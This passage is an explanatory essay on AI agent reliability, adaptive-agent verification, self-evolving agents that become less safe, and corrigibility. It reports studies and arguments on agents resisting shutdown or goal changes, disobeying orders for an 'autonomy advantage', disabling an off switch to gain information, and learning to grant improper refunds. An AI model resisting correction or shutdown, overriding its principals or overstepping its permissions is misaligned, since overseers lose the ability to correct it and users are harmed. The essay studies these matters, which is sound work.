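If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

and its overall score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

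An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores 0.64. An agent that never succeeds scores 1, the same as one that always does. This makes sense for a measure of consistency, because someone who knows that an agent always fails at a task can give the task to another agent or person. Agents with equal success rates can also score differently. An agent that completes the same six tasks out of ten every time scores 1, while one with a 60 per cent chance on each task scores 0.04.

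The published scores are based on only five attempts, however, which makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they would over many attempts. An agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would score 0 in the long run, but its score from five attempts would average 0.2, because small samples are often lopsided.

An earlier version of the formula had the opposite problem. It gave a score of 0 to any task on which the attempts did not all end the same way, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard. In *New Paper*, a post about the first draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30 to 75 per cent, which is too low by the corrected formula.

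### Accuracy improved more than reliability

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent. Overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. The dashboard's scores for three of the agents show where the differences lie:

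| | Least accurate agent | GPT-5.5 | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Consistency (all metrics) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

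The least accurate agent had higher outcome consistency than GPT-5.5, presumably because it failed many tasks every time it tried them. The most accurate agent was almost five times as accurate as the least accurate, but its overall reliability was only 0.16 higher. Its better Brier score accounts for about four-fifths of that difference.

The Brier score can rise without an agent getting better at judging individual tasks. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that is always 90 per cent confident would score 0.35 if it succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and 0.83 if it succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination is a better test of whether an agent's confidence separates the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the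 most accurate agent scored only 0.54.

The Brier score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. This strengthens their main conclusion, because part of the modest gain in reliability may be a gain in accuracy. They call the gain "small", but its size depends on how it is measured. The most accurate agent's reliability score was about half as far from 1 as the least accurate agent's, while its failure rate was about three-quarters lower.

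Progress also depended on the type of task. Over the two years of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. A customer-service agent has a fixed set of tools, while an agent searching the web can visit almost any site.

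All 15 agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. Similarly, a strong chess player's moves are harder to predict than the result of the game. There were exceptions, including an agent with 79.0 per cent accuracy that tied for the highest score for consistency in the order of its actions.

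In robustness tests, most agents coped well when their tools failed, but several did noticeably worse when a user rephrased the request. Predictions based on an agent's past performance therefore need to account for changes in how requests are worded.

Newer models broke fewer rules. On the dashboard, the agents kept to the rules in 67 to 99 per cent of tasks. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations in customer service. Rabanser and colleagues write that most violations were of low to moderate severity, but this may understate their severity. For each task with a violation, they weighted the worst one at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high, and the average weight was 0.5 or more for ten of the 15 agents. Their "medium" category also covers most of the range that the instructions to GPT-4o called "high". The better agents rarely broke rules, so their averages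 rest on few cases.

The study is also limited because Rabanser and colleagues used only one surrounding program for each benchmark, and others might produce different results. In their post, they also discuss why reliability might not remain a barrier. Unpredictable failures might stop mattering if agents became accurate enough, although the researchers think high-stakes autonomous work would require accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. Even with slower progress on reliability, agents would be fully reliable in three years if the trend in the first draft continued in a straight line. Rabanser and colleagues doubt this because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

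The newest model in the study was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, and Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have appeared since, and all three are on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, where the leading agent passed 45.9 per cent of 122 long professional tasks. Agents still fail at such work often enough for the pattern of their failures to matter, but a pass rate does not show whether they fail at the same tasks each time.

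### Systematic and erratic failures

An observer who expects an agent to fail sometimes may still want to know whether it will keep failing in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail systematically, as if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or erratically, with mistakes that serve no goal. They divided a model's error into two parts:

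error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if all the errors are systematic and 1 if all are erratic.

Suppose two coding agents each write a program that has to pass four tests. The first agent's program passes the same two tests every time. Its average error is 0.5, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second agent's program has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test. Its error is also 0.5, but 0.25 comes from bias and 0.25 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

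If the second agent improved to a 90 per cent chance on each test, its error would fall to 0.1. Of this, 0.01 would be bias and 0.09 variance, so its error-incoherence would rise to 0.9. Its outcome consistency on each test would rise from 0 to 0.64 by Rabanser and colleagues' formula. The agent would be more consistent and also more "incoherent", because outcome consistency covers every attempt, while error-incoherence describes only the errors that remain. High error-incoherence does not mean that an agent behaves erratically most of the time.

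Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took, divided them into groups of equal size, and compared the groups. Error-incoherence increased with the length of reasoning or the number of actions for all the models and tasks.

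Harder questions take longer, so this could have been an effect of difficulty. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in the two halves.

This means differences between questions cannot be the whole explanation, but it does not show that thinking longer causes erratic errors. An attempt may run long because the model has already become confused. Deliberately giving models more room to reason slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, which supports this reading.

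As the Qwen3 models got larger, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less erratic on easy questions but more erratic on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long path reliably. Such results need care because, as the coding example shows, a model can become more "incoherent" simply by correcting its systematic errors.

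Rabanser and colleagues found less uniform results on GAIA, where outcomes became more consistent on harder tasks for some models and less consistent for others. This is probably partly because a model that nearly always fails a difficult task scores well for consistency.

Erratic errors are easier to reduce when an agent can try again. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model had a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging eight answers would reduce its total error from 0.4 to about 0.14. But many actions cannot be averaged, such as cancelling a stranger's booking in the gym case.

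Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from models that are now old, such as Sonnet 4 from May 2025. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 have appeared since they published the study in January 2026. Newer agents also work on much longer tasks, so the relationship with length may matter more for them, though training may have changed it.

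The conclusion also depends on a well-specified goal. The tasks had clear targets, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives matched these targets reasonably well. They worry that where an objective differs from what the designers intended, this difference will account for most of the error as models improve, because more capable models make fewer mistakes of other kinds.

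An agent can also pursue its goal consistently but by unpredictable methods. One that cared only about its user's place on a gym class's waiting list might get him into the class every week by a different unfair method. A measure based on his place in the class would show no variance, but the other members could not predict whose booking would disappear next. They would have to rely on the gym's software to refuse the agent's request.

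## Letting an agent learn while keeping guarantees

If the gym's software refuses every request to change another member's booking, it will keep doing so however much the agent learns. But many limits are not enforced from outside the agent. If only the delivery robot's own program stops it from taking the stairs with a hot drink, a guarantee about that program may no longer hold once the robot learns something. Diana Gordon, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, worked on this problem in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000). She wanted agents to be adaptive, predictable and timely, and admitted that these requirements seem contradictory at first. Learning can have unintended side effects, and checking for them may take longer than the agent can wait.

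The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot from harming a human or allowing one to come to harm. Gordon considered the law too general to implement directly. A designer has to replace it with specific properties that a computer can test, such as "Never delete a user's file".

### Checking every possible run

Gordon's agents follow finite-state plans. A finite-state plan has a limited number of states, a list of the actions the agent may take in each state, and rules for moving between states. Her main example is a planetary mission with three agents. A far rover collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which we can call the carrier. The carrier takes them to a lander, which also transmits data to Earth. The far rover is always either collecting or delivering, and the carrier is either receiving or delivering. The lander has three states:

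| Lander's state | Permitted actions | Next state if the carrier receives | Next state if the carrier delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | transmit or pause | receiving if it transmitted, pausing if it paused | transmitting |
| Receiving | receive | transmitting | receiving |
| Pausing | pause | receiving | transmitting |

At each step, all three agents act at once, observe what the others did and move to their next states.

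Gordon studies invariance and response properties. An invariance property forbids something at all times. In the example, the carrier must never deliver while the lander transmits. A response property requires one event to eventually follow another. In the example, whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must later receive.

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a plan has such a property. The model checker combines the three plans into a joint plan, with a state for each combination of the agents' states (here 2 × 2 × 3 = 12). It then starts from every possible starting state and follows every permitted action to find all the reachable states. If it never finds the forbidden combination, the invariance property holds in every run, however long. Otherwise, it outputs the sequence of actions that led to that combination, called a counterexample.

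Response properties need a different search, because the model checker can't tell from a single moment that an event will never happen. A plan with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state if it runs forever, so the checker looks for a loop that the agents could enter after the far rover delivers and in which the lander never receives.

Gordon's model checker confirmed that the mission had both properties. The invariance property depends on timing. If the far rover hands over samples while the lander is transmitting, the carrier switches to delivering at the same moment the lander switches to receiving, so the lander has stopped transmitting by the time the carrier delivers.

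The number of joint states grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states. Gordon reports that special techniques could already check a system with 10¹²⁰ states, but few were fully automatic, and none were designed to recheck a plan quickly after an agent had learned something.

### One safe change and one unsafe change

In Gordon's framework, designers write the first plans or use an evolutionary algorithm to produce them in simulation. They check the plans, repair any that fail and send the agents out. When an agent later changes its plan, the agent with the most computing power checks the joint plan again. If the check fails, the counterexample helps the agents choose a different change or a repair, and the cycle continues. (Gordon left the method of repair to future work.)

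Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander deletes "transmit" from its permitted actions. Its only remaining action in the transmitting state is to pause. Because the lander never transmits, the carrier can never deliver while the lander is transmitting, so the invariance property still holds.

Suppose instead that the lander has fallen behind with its data and learns to keep transmitting when it would previously have switched to receiving. This can cause a conflict even though the lander takes no action that it could not take before. If the far rover hands over samples during a transmission, the carrier still switches to delivering but the lander stays in the transmitting state, so at the next step the lander may transmit while the carrier delivers. The lander would not discover this by examining its own plan, because the problem exists only in the joint plan.

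### Changes that are safe in advance

Some changes need no new check. Let L(S) be the set of all action sequences that plan S permits. The plan has property P if every sequence in L(S) has it. If an agent deletes a transition between states, or narrows the conditions for one, the new plan S′ permits no new sequences, so

L(S′) ⊆ L(S)

and every sequence in L(S′) also has P. Gordon's proof covers any property that her logic can express and plans of any size. It also holds when several agents change their own plans separately. Adding a transition or widening its conditions may permit new sequences, so the agent has to check the result.

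An agent can also move a condition from one transition to another. Suppose the delivery robot turns back whenever it finds the study door shut, and then learns to wait at the door instead. It still takes no forbidden action, but it might wait forever and never deliver the coffee. The change preserves the invariance property and breaks the response property. Gordon's results for the main types of change are as follows:

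| Change to the plan | Invariance properties | Response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an action or transition, or narrow a condition | safe | safe |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or to one that stays in that state | safe in a single plan, but needs a check if agents have separate plans | needs a check |
| Add an action or transition, or widen a condition | needs a check | needs a check |

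Deleting actions is safe only in that it preserves the stated properties. The lander with the broken transmitter passes every check but sends nothing to Earth. A plan that permits no action sequences would have every property, and Gordon notes that the learner must make sure it has not produced such a plan.

For changes that do need a check, she wrote programs that re-examine only what the change could affect. In experiments with three randomly generated plans of 45 states each, checking an invariance property after a random change took about 0.001 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for a full check. Checking a response property took 0.09 seconds instead of 0.77. The largest speed-up came from a special test for response properties after an agent widened a condition in a single joint plan. This test took 6 millionths of a second, while the full check took about 48 minutes, nearly half a billion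 times as long.

That comparison makes the quick test look better than it is. The full check listed every violation it found, over 12,500 on average, and ran another search after each one. The quick test only accepted or rejected the change, and half its verdicts on these plans were false alarms. But it never accepted a change that would break the property. A false alarm makes the agent give up a useful change, but the agent can try another one almost immediately.

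### What a neural network lacks

Gordon's method requires a finite model of the agent and precisely stated properties. It does not cover plans that involve chance or properties with deadlines. For example, it can verify that a robot will eventually deliver the coffee, but not that it will do so by a given time.

A neural network does not provide such a model. Usually no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "receive when the carrier delivers". Training typically adjusts many weights at once, and each can affect behaviour in many situations, so nothing in training corresponds to deleting one transition. Testing every input is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 words. The properties are hard to state as well. "Transmit" is a single symbol in the lander's plan, but a language-model agent could harm somebody with any of countless messages.

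One partial solution is run-time verification, in which a separate program, the monitor, checks the agent's behaviour as it happens. The monitor can be simple even if the agent is not. For the rovers, it would need only two states, and would switch from "no violation" to "violation" when the carrier delivered and the lander transmitted at the same step. If a monitor reads commands before they reach the motors, it can also block any that would cause a violation. This works for any kind of agent, including one that runs on a neural network.

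However, a monitor checks only the current run, and may intervene at a bad moment. Gordon notes that if designers rely on a run-time check to block an action, they have no assurance that the rest of the plan will work without that action. If a monitor stops a delivery robot at the top of the stairs, the robot might stay there instead of delivering the coffee. The monitor also cannot establish that an "eventually" property has failed, because the event could still happen, so designers have to set a deadline. It must also be able to detect the relevant facts, such as whether there is a hot drink in the gripper.

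Another partial solution is to put the agent's decisions in a part of the program that a model checker can examine. A belief-desire-intention agent keeps explicit records of what it believes, what it wants and which plans it has committed to, and uses rules to connect them. For example, a rule might make the delivery robot drop any plan that involves the stairs when it believes it is holding a hot drink. A model checker can check every combination of the relevant beliefs and prove that the robot never intends to use the stairs while it believes it is holding a hot drink.

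Neural networks can still interpret the camera images and steer the wheels, and they can keep learning. But the proof covers only what the robot believes and intends, not whether its beliefs are true. If the vision network started classifying full mugs as empty, the robot could carry hot coffee down the stairs without violating the property.

### Agents that change themselves

Some language-model agents now revise their own memory, tools, workflow or weights, usually to perform better at their tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes also make agents less safe.

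In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software repairs three times and summarised the strategies it had learned. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with those summaries in its context. In another, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B, using ordinary programming problems. Both agents became much less safe, although neither model's weights changed. Prompting the first agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, and the second to consider safety when combining answers, helped only a little.

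| | Before | After the changes | With the added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow looked innocuous: it made three separate attempts at each problem and then selected an answer. But Shao and colleagues found that the selection step could favour a more detailed but harmful answer. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If each attempt had a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refused only when all three attempts did, it would refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8 per cent, of the time. This is close to the observed 5.6 per cent, although attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent.

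An agent can also learn the wrong lesson about its job from memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of past actions and feedback in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. In one case, a medical agent whose history favoured reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The models acted against the interests of users or other affected people in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, and in 51.4 per cent when a prompt told them not to treat memories as rules. Without the histories, they never did so. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the study shows how agents respond to misleading experience, but not how often they would acquire it.

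A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service suggests how learning can undermine an agent's safety. The agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed.

Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems, and all had become less safe. The researchers repeated the training with two models for 200 steps, testing them every ten, and safety declined throughout. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

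The evidence about tools is harder to interpret. Eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write and save a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. In the second, it could use the tool where this might be dangerous, such as on an archive designed to reach files outside the chosen folder. The agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. But an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might make the same mistake, so this figure alone does not show that reusing saved tools made the agents less safe.

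Agents were also poor at spotting malicious code in tools from the internet. The best of six models refused 7.28 per cent of the malicious samples, but a prompt to assess safety first raised this to 69.0 per cent.

*SEABench* (2026) criticises Shao and colleagues for comparing agents before and after they changed without tracing specific failures to specific changes. Some failures might have happened by chance or for other reasons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues partly answer this objection in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). They let agents build up memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. The share of harmful tasks the agents carried out rose in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models and three benchmarks.

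To check whether the longer prompts were responsible, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories from five of the agents and added the same amount of text to their general instructions. On harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's failure rate was 37 per cent at first, 51 per cent with memories and 38 per cent with the extra instructions. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 17, 22 and 17 per cent. The content of the memories therefore seems to have caused most of the increase. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may react differently.

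Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to what the agents remember. Memories of harmless tasks describe how to do things, such as lighting something in a kitchen, and contain little about when not to act. In Gordon's terms, they are more like added transitions than deleted ones. When agents also stored memories of refusing harmful tasks, they behaved more safely but began to refuse harmless requests too, much as a plan becomes useless when too many transitions are deleted.

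Developers could adapt Gordon's cycle by retesting an agent after every change and reversing the change if the agent fails. Shao and colleagues propose similar checks for tools but did not test them. A program would scan each new tool for vulnerabilities before the agent saved it, and a language model would judge whether the tool was safe each time the agent reused it in a new context. Tests provide weaker assurance than model checking because they cover only a sample of situations. An agent that fulfils 3 per cent of harmful requests has about a 5 per cent chance of fulfilling none in a test of 100. Testing only at long intervals would also be risky, since the customer-service agent went from stable to unsafe within ten rounds.

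### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Regulators have a similar problem when a product changes after they have approved it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of AI medical software to submit a "predetermined change control plan". According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one. *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) reports that the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact.

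For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it every three months on new images. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95 per cent of the fractures in a fixed test set before release. Extending the program to look for tumours would fall outside this plan. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not legally binding.

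The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems. They must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements, and must pass a new one after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives examples such as a change of operating system that may affect compliance, or a new intended purpose. *Article 43*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to one of these systems is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

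Both approaches resemble Gordon's separation of changes known in advance to be safe from those that need a new check. Gordon could prove that certain changes preserve a property, but a medical manufacturer has to rely largely on tests. The manufacturer must also be able to describe the changes beforehand. It can do this for scheduled retraining with a fixed test, but nobody can list every note that an agent will write for itself after future tasks.

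A provider might instead limit what the notes can affect. For example, the notes could influence which websites the agent consults but not which tools it may use. Article 43 does not make clear whether this would count as determining the changes in advance. Such a limit also would not have stopped the customer-service agent from learning to issue too many refunds, because it already had permission to issue them. The provider would have needed to limit the refunds themselves.

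## Acting on one's own judgment or deferring to a person

A provider can set limits, such as a cap on refunds, only on actions it has foreseen. When an agent learns something harmful that nobody foresaw, a person has to be able to stop it, undo the change or give it a different goal. In 2015, Nate Soares and his colleagues called an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists such corrections, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and stays correctable as it changes.

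Corrigibility can conflict with rationality, because deference means letting a person's decision override the agent's own judgment of which action is best.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His main example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The argument that it would resist shutdown has four steps:

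1. The robot chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. It will play less chess if somebody switches it off.
3. It can foresee this, and can do something to make a shutdown less likely.
4. It therefore does so, unless this would cost it more chess than it saves.

Almost any goal could give a robot a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no fear of death. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

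The same reasoning applies to changing the goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Judged by its original goal, that change would be a disaster, so the agent has reason to prevent it. He allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to the contents of the goal itself, so that changing the goal fulfils it. Storing the goal might take so much memory that the agent does better by deleting an unused part. Or an agent might deter attackers by visibly adopting a goal of retaliation. None of these exceptions would help an owner who wanted the delivery robot to give less weight to tidiness.

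In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic. The steps follow from one another, but each depends on an assumption that may be false.

Omohundro supports the first step by arguing that an agent can be exploited if it does not maximise expected utility. Thornley's policy for agents with preferential gaps gives reason to doubt this. The second step treats the agent as having one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many, including respect for what people want. Staying on would help the robot play chess, but if its owner had asked it to stop, staying on might still be worse by the robot's goals as a whole. Whether the robot would resist being switched off then depends on how much weight each goal has, which the argument does not establish.

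The third step requires an opportunity, and a chess program that can only output moves cannot protect its power supply. Omohundro answers that a truly intelligent system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, but that depends on how capable the system is, and having a goal does not alone make it capable.

Thorstad mainly asks whether people could stop an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe. He points out that such a catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals an agent might have. The argument covers this case only if the agent cares little about human welfare or cares much more about something else. He shows that the likelihood of such agents needs a separate argument, but not that they are unlikely.

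Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once somebody has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. In 2024, Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of the consequences. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it had defied a request to stop, and that the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful.

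### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model in which a person's decision is evidence of an action's value. A robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much a particular action is worth to them, an amount called U. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows U, lets it go ahead when U is at least zero and otherwise switches it off.

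Acting is worth E[U] on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person allows the good cases and blocks the bad ones. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of either. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, the gain is greater than zero.

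Suppose the tidying robot finds a pile of old letters. It estimates a 0.6 chance that they are rubbish and a 0.4 chance that its owner treasures them. Throwing them away is worth 10 points to the owner in the first case and −12 in the second, so doing it without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 points. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner would stop it from discarding letters they treasure. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even without a rule that requires it.

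The robot loses this reason to wait if the shutdown is unrelated to U. If a power cut had an even chance of stopping the robot while it waited, waiting would be worth half of 1.2 points, which is less than acting at once. Omohundro's chess robot is in a similar position, because it learns nothing from its owner's decision about how to play more chess.

People also make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, the robot throws away rubbish only with probability 1 − e, and throws away treasured letters with probability e. Waiting is then worth

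0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

which falls to 1.2 when e is about 0.44. An owner who is right only slightly more often than a coin is still worth asking. But the threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the letters are rubbish | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Error rate at which waiting loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 − 10.8e | about 0.44 |
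| 95% | 8.9 | 9.5 − 10.1e | about 0.06 |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 − 10.02e | about 0.01 |

An owner who is wrong 10 per cent of the time could stop the first robot but not the other two.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model in which people rarely err when much is at stake. The person lets the robot act with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

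σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The first makes up for this loss to the extent that the robot is unsure and the person's answer depends on what the action is worth. When a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool, both parts of the first term are small, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

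A designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a very unsure robot is bad at choosing what to propose. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### When disobedience pays

In the off-switch game, the person can only approve or block what the robot proposes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a setting in which the person orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to obey. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders something else, and is less likely to make large mistakes than small ones. Milli and colleagues compared a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the person's preferences from all the orders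 so far and does what is best by that estimate.

Suppose the owner wants every parcel in the same room, either the study or the hall, but names the wrong room one time in five. An obedient robot takes 80 per cent of parcels to the right room. A robot that follows the majority of orders so far disobeys the third order if it contradicts the first two. This happens 16 per cent of the time, and the robot is right in four out of five of those cases, so it delivers the third parcel correctly 89.6 per cent of the time. Eventually, it delivers almost every parcel correctly while obeying only about 80 per cent of orders.

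Milli and colleagues call the extra reward the "autonomy advantage". They prove that a robot making the best use of past orders never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the person never errs. When the person errs more often, the advantage takes longer to appear because the orders are less informative, but it eventually becomes larger.

These proofs assume that the robot has an accurate model of the person. Suppose the owner wants parcels in the study on weekdays and in the hall at weekends, but the robot's model does not include the day of the week. The robot hears "study" about 63 per cent of the time, so it treats the other orders as mistakes and puts every parcel in the study. That is right on five days out of seven, or 71 per cent of the time, so the owner would be better off with the obedient robot.

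Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that determined what the person wanted. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually gained the full advantage over a robot that always obeyed. A model that is too complex is therefore safer than one that is too simple.

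If a robot's model of its owner's preferences lacks a feature, some orders can even become impossible for the robot to follow. Suppose a robot can carry coffee at three evenly spaced speeds, and its model assumes only that the owner likes or dislikes speed. The robot will then choose the fastest or the slowest speed, but not the middle one, even if the owner orders it for a good reason, such as avoiding spills.

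Orders like this can also reveal that the robot's model is wrong. In one version, the robot obeyed its first ten orders whatever it thought of them, and checked whether it would have followed each one if that had been the only order it had received. A robot with an adequate model and a suitable method of estimation should nearly always pass this check. If a robot often failed, it kept obeying orders. This rule improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

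The robot estimated preferences by maximum likelihood, which picks the preferences that make the past orders most probable. This method follows a first order whenever any other method of this type would, and its choices do not depend on knowing how error-prone the person is. The theoretically best method lacks both properties. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should meanwhile prefer methods that err towards obedience. This advice is sensible, although their test detects a missing feature only if single orders cannot be explained without it. The test would not help with the weekend parcels, because either room could be the favourite.

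### What the agent knows and what it could find out

One objection to relying on uncertainty, which the table of thresholds already shows, is that a robot becomes more confident as it learns from its owner, so it has less reason to defer. If it were certain that the letters were rubbish, waiting would be worth 10 × (1 − e), and any chance of a mistake would make waiting worse than acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the person makes mistakes, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

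Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that the person in their game is the only source of information about U. If the robot could learn U by reading the letters, it could disable its switch, read them and then decide. That would be worth the full 6 points, more than asking an owner who makes mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as dependent on where an agent can get its information and how well its confidence matches the facts.

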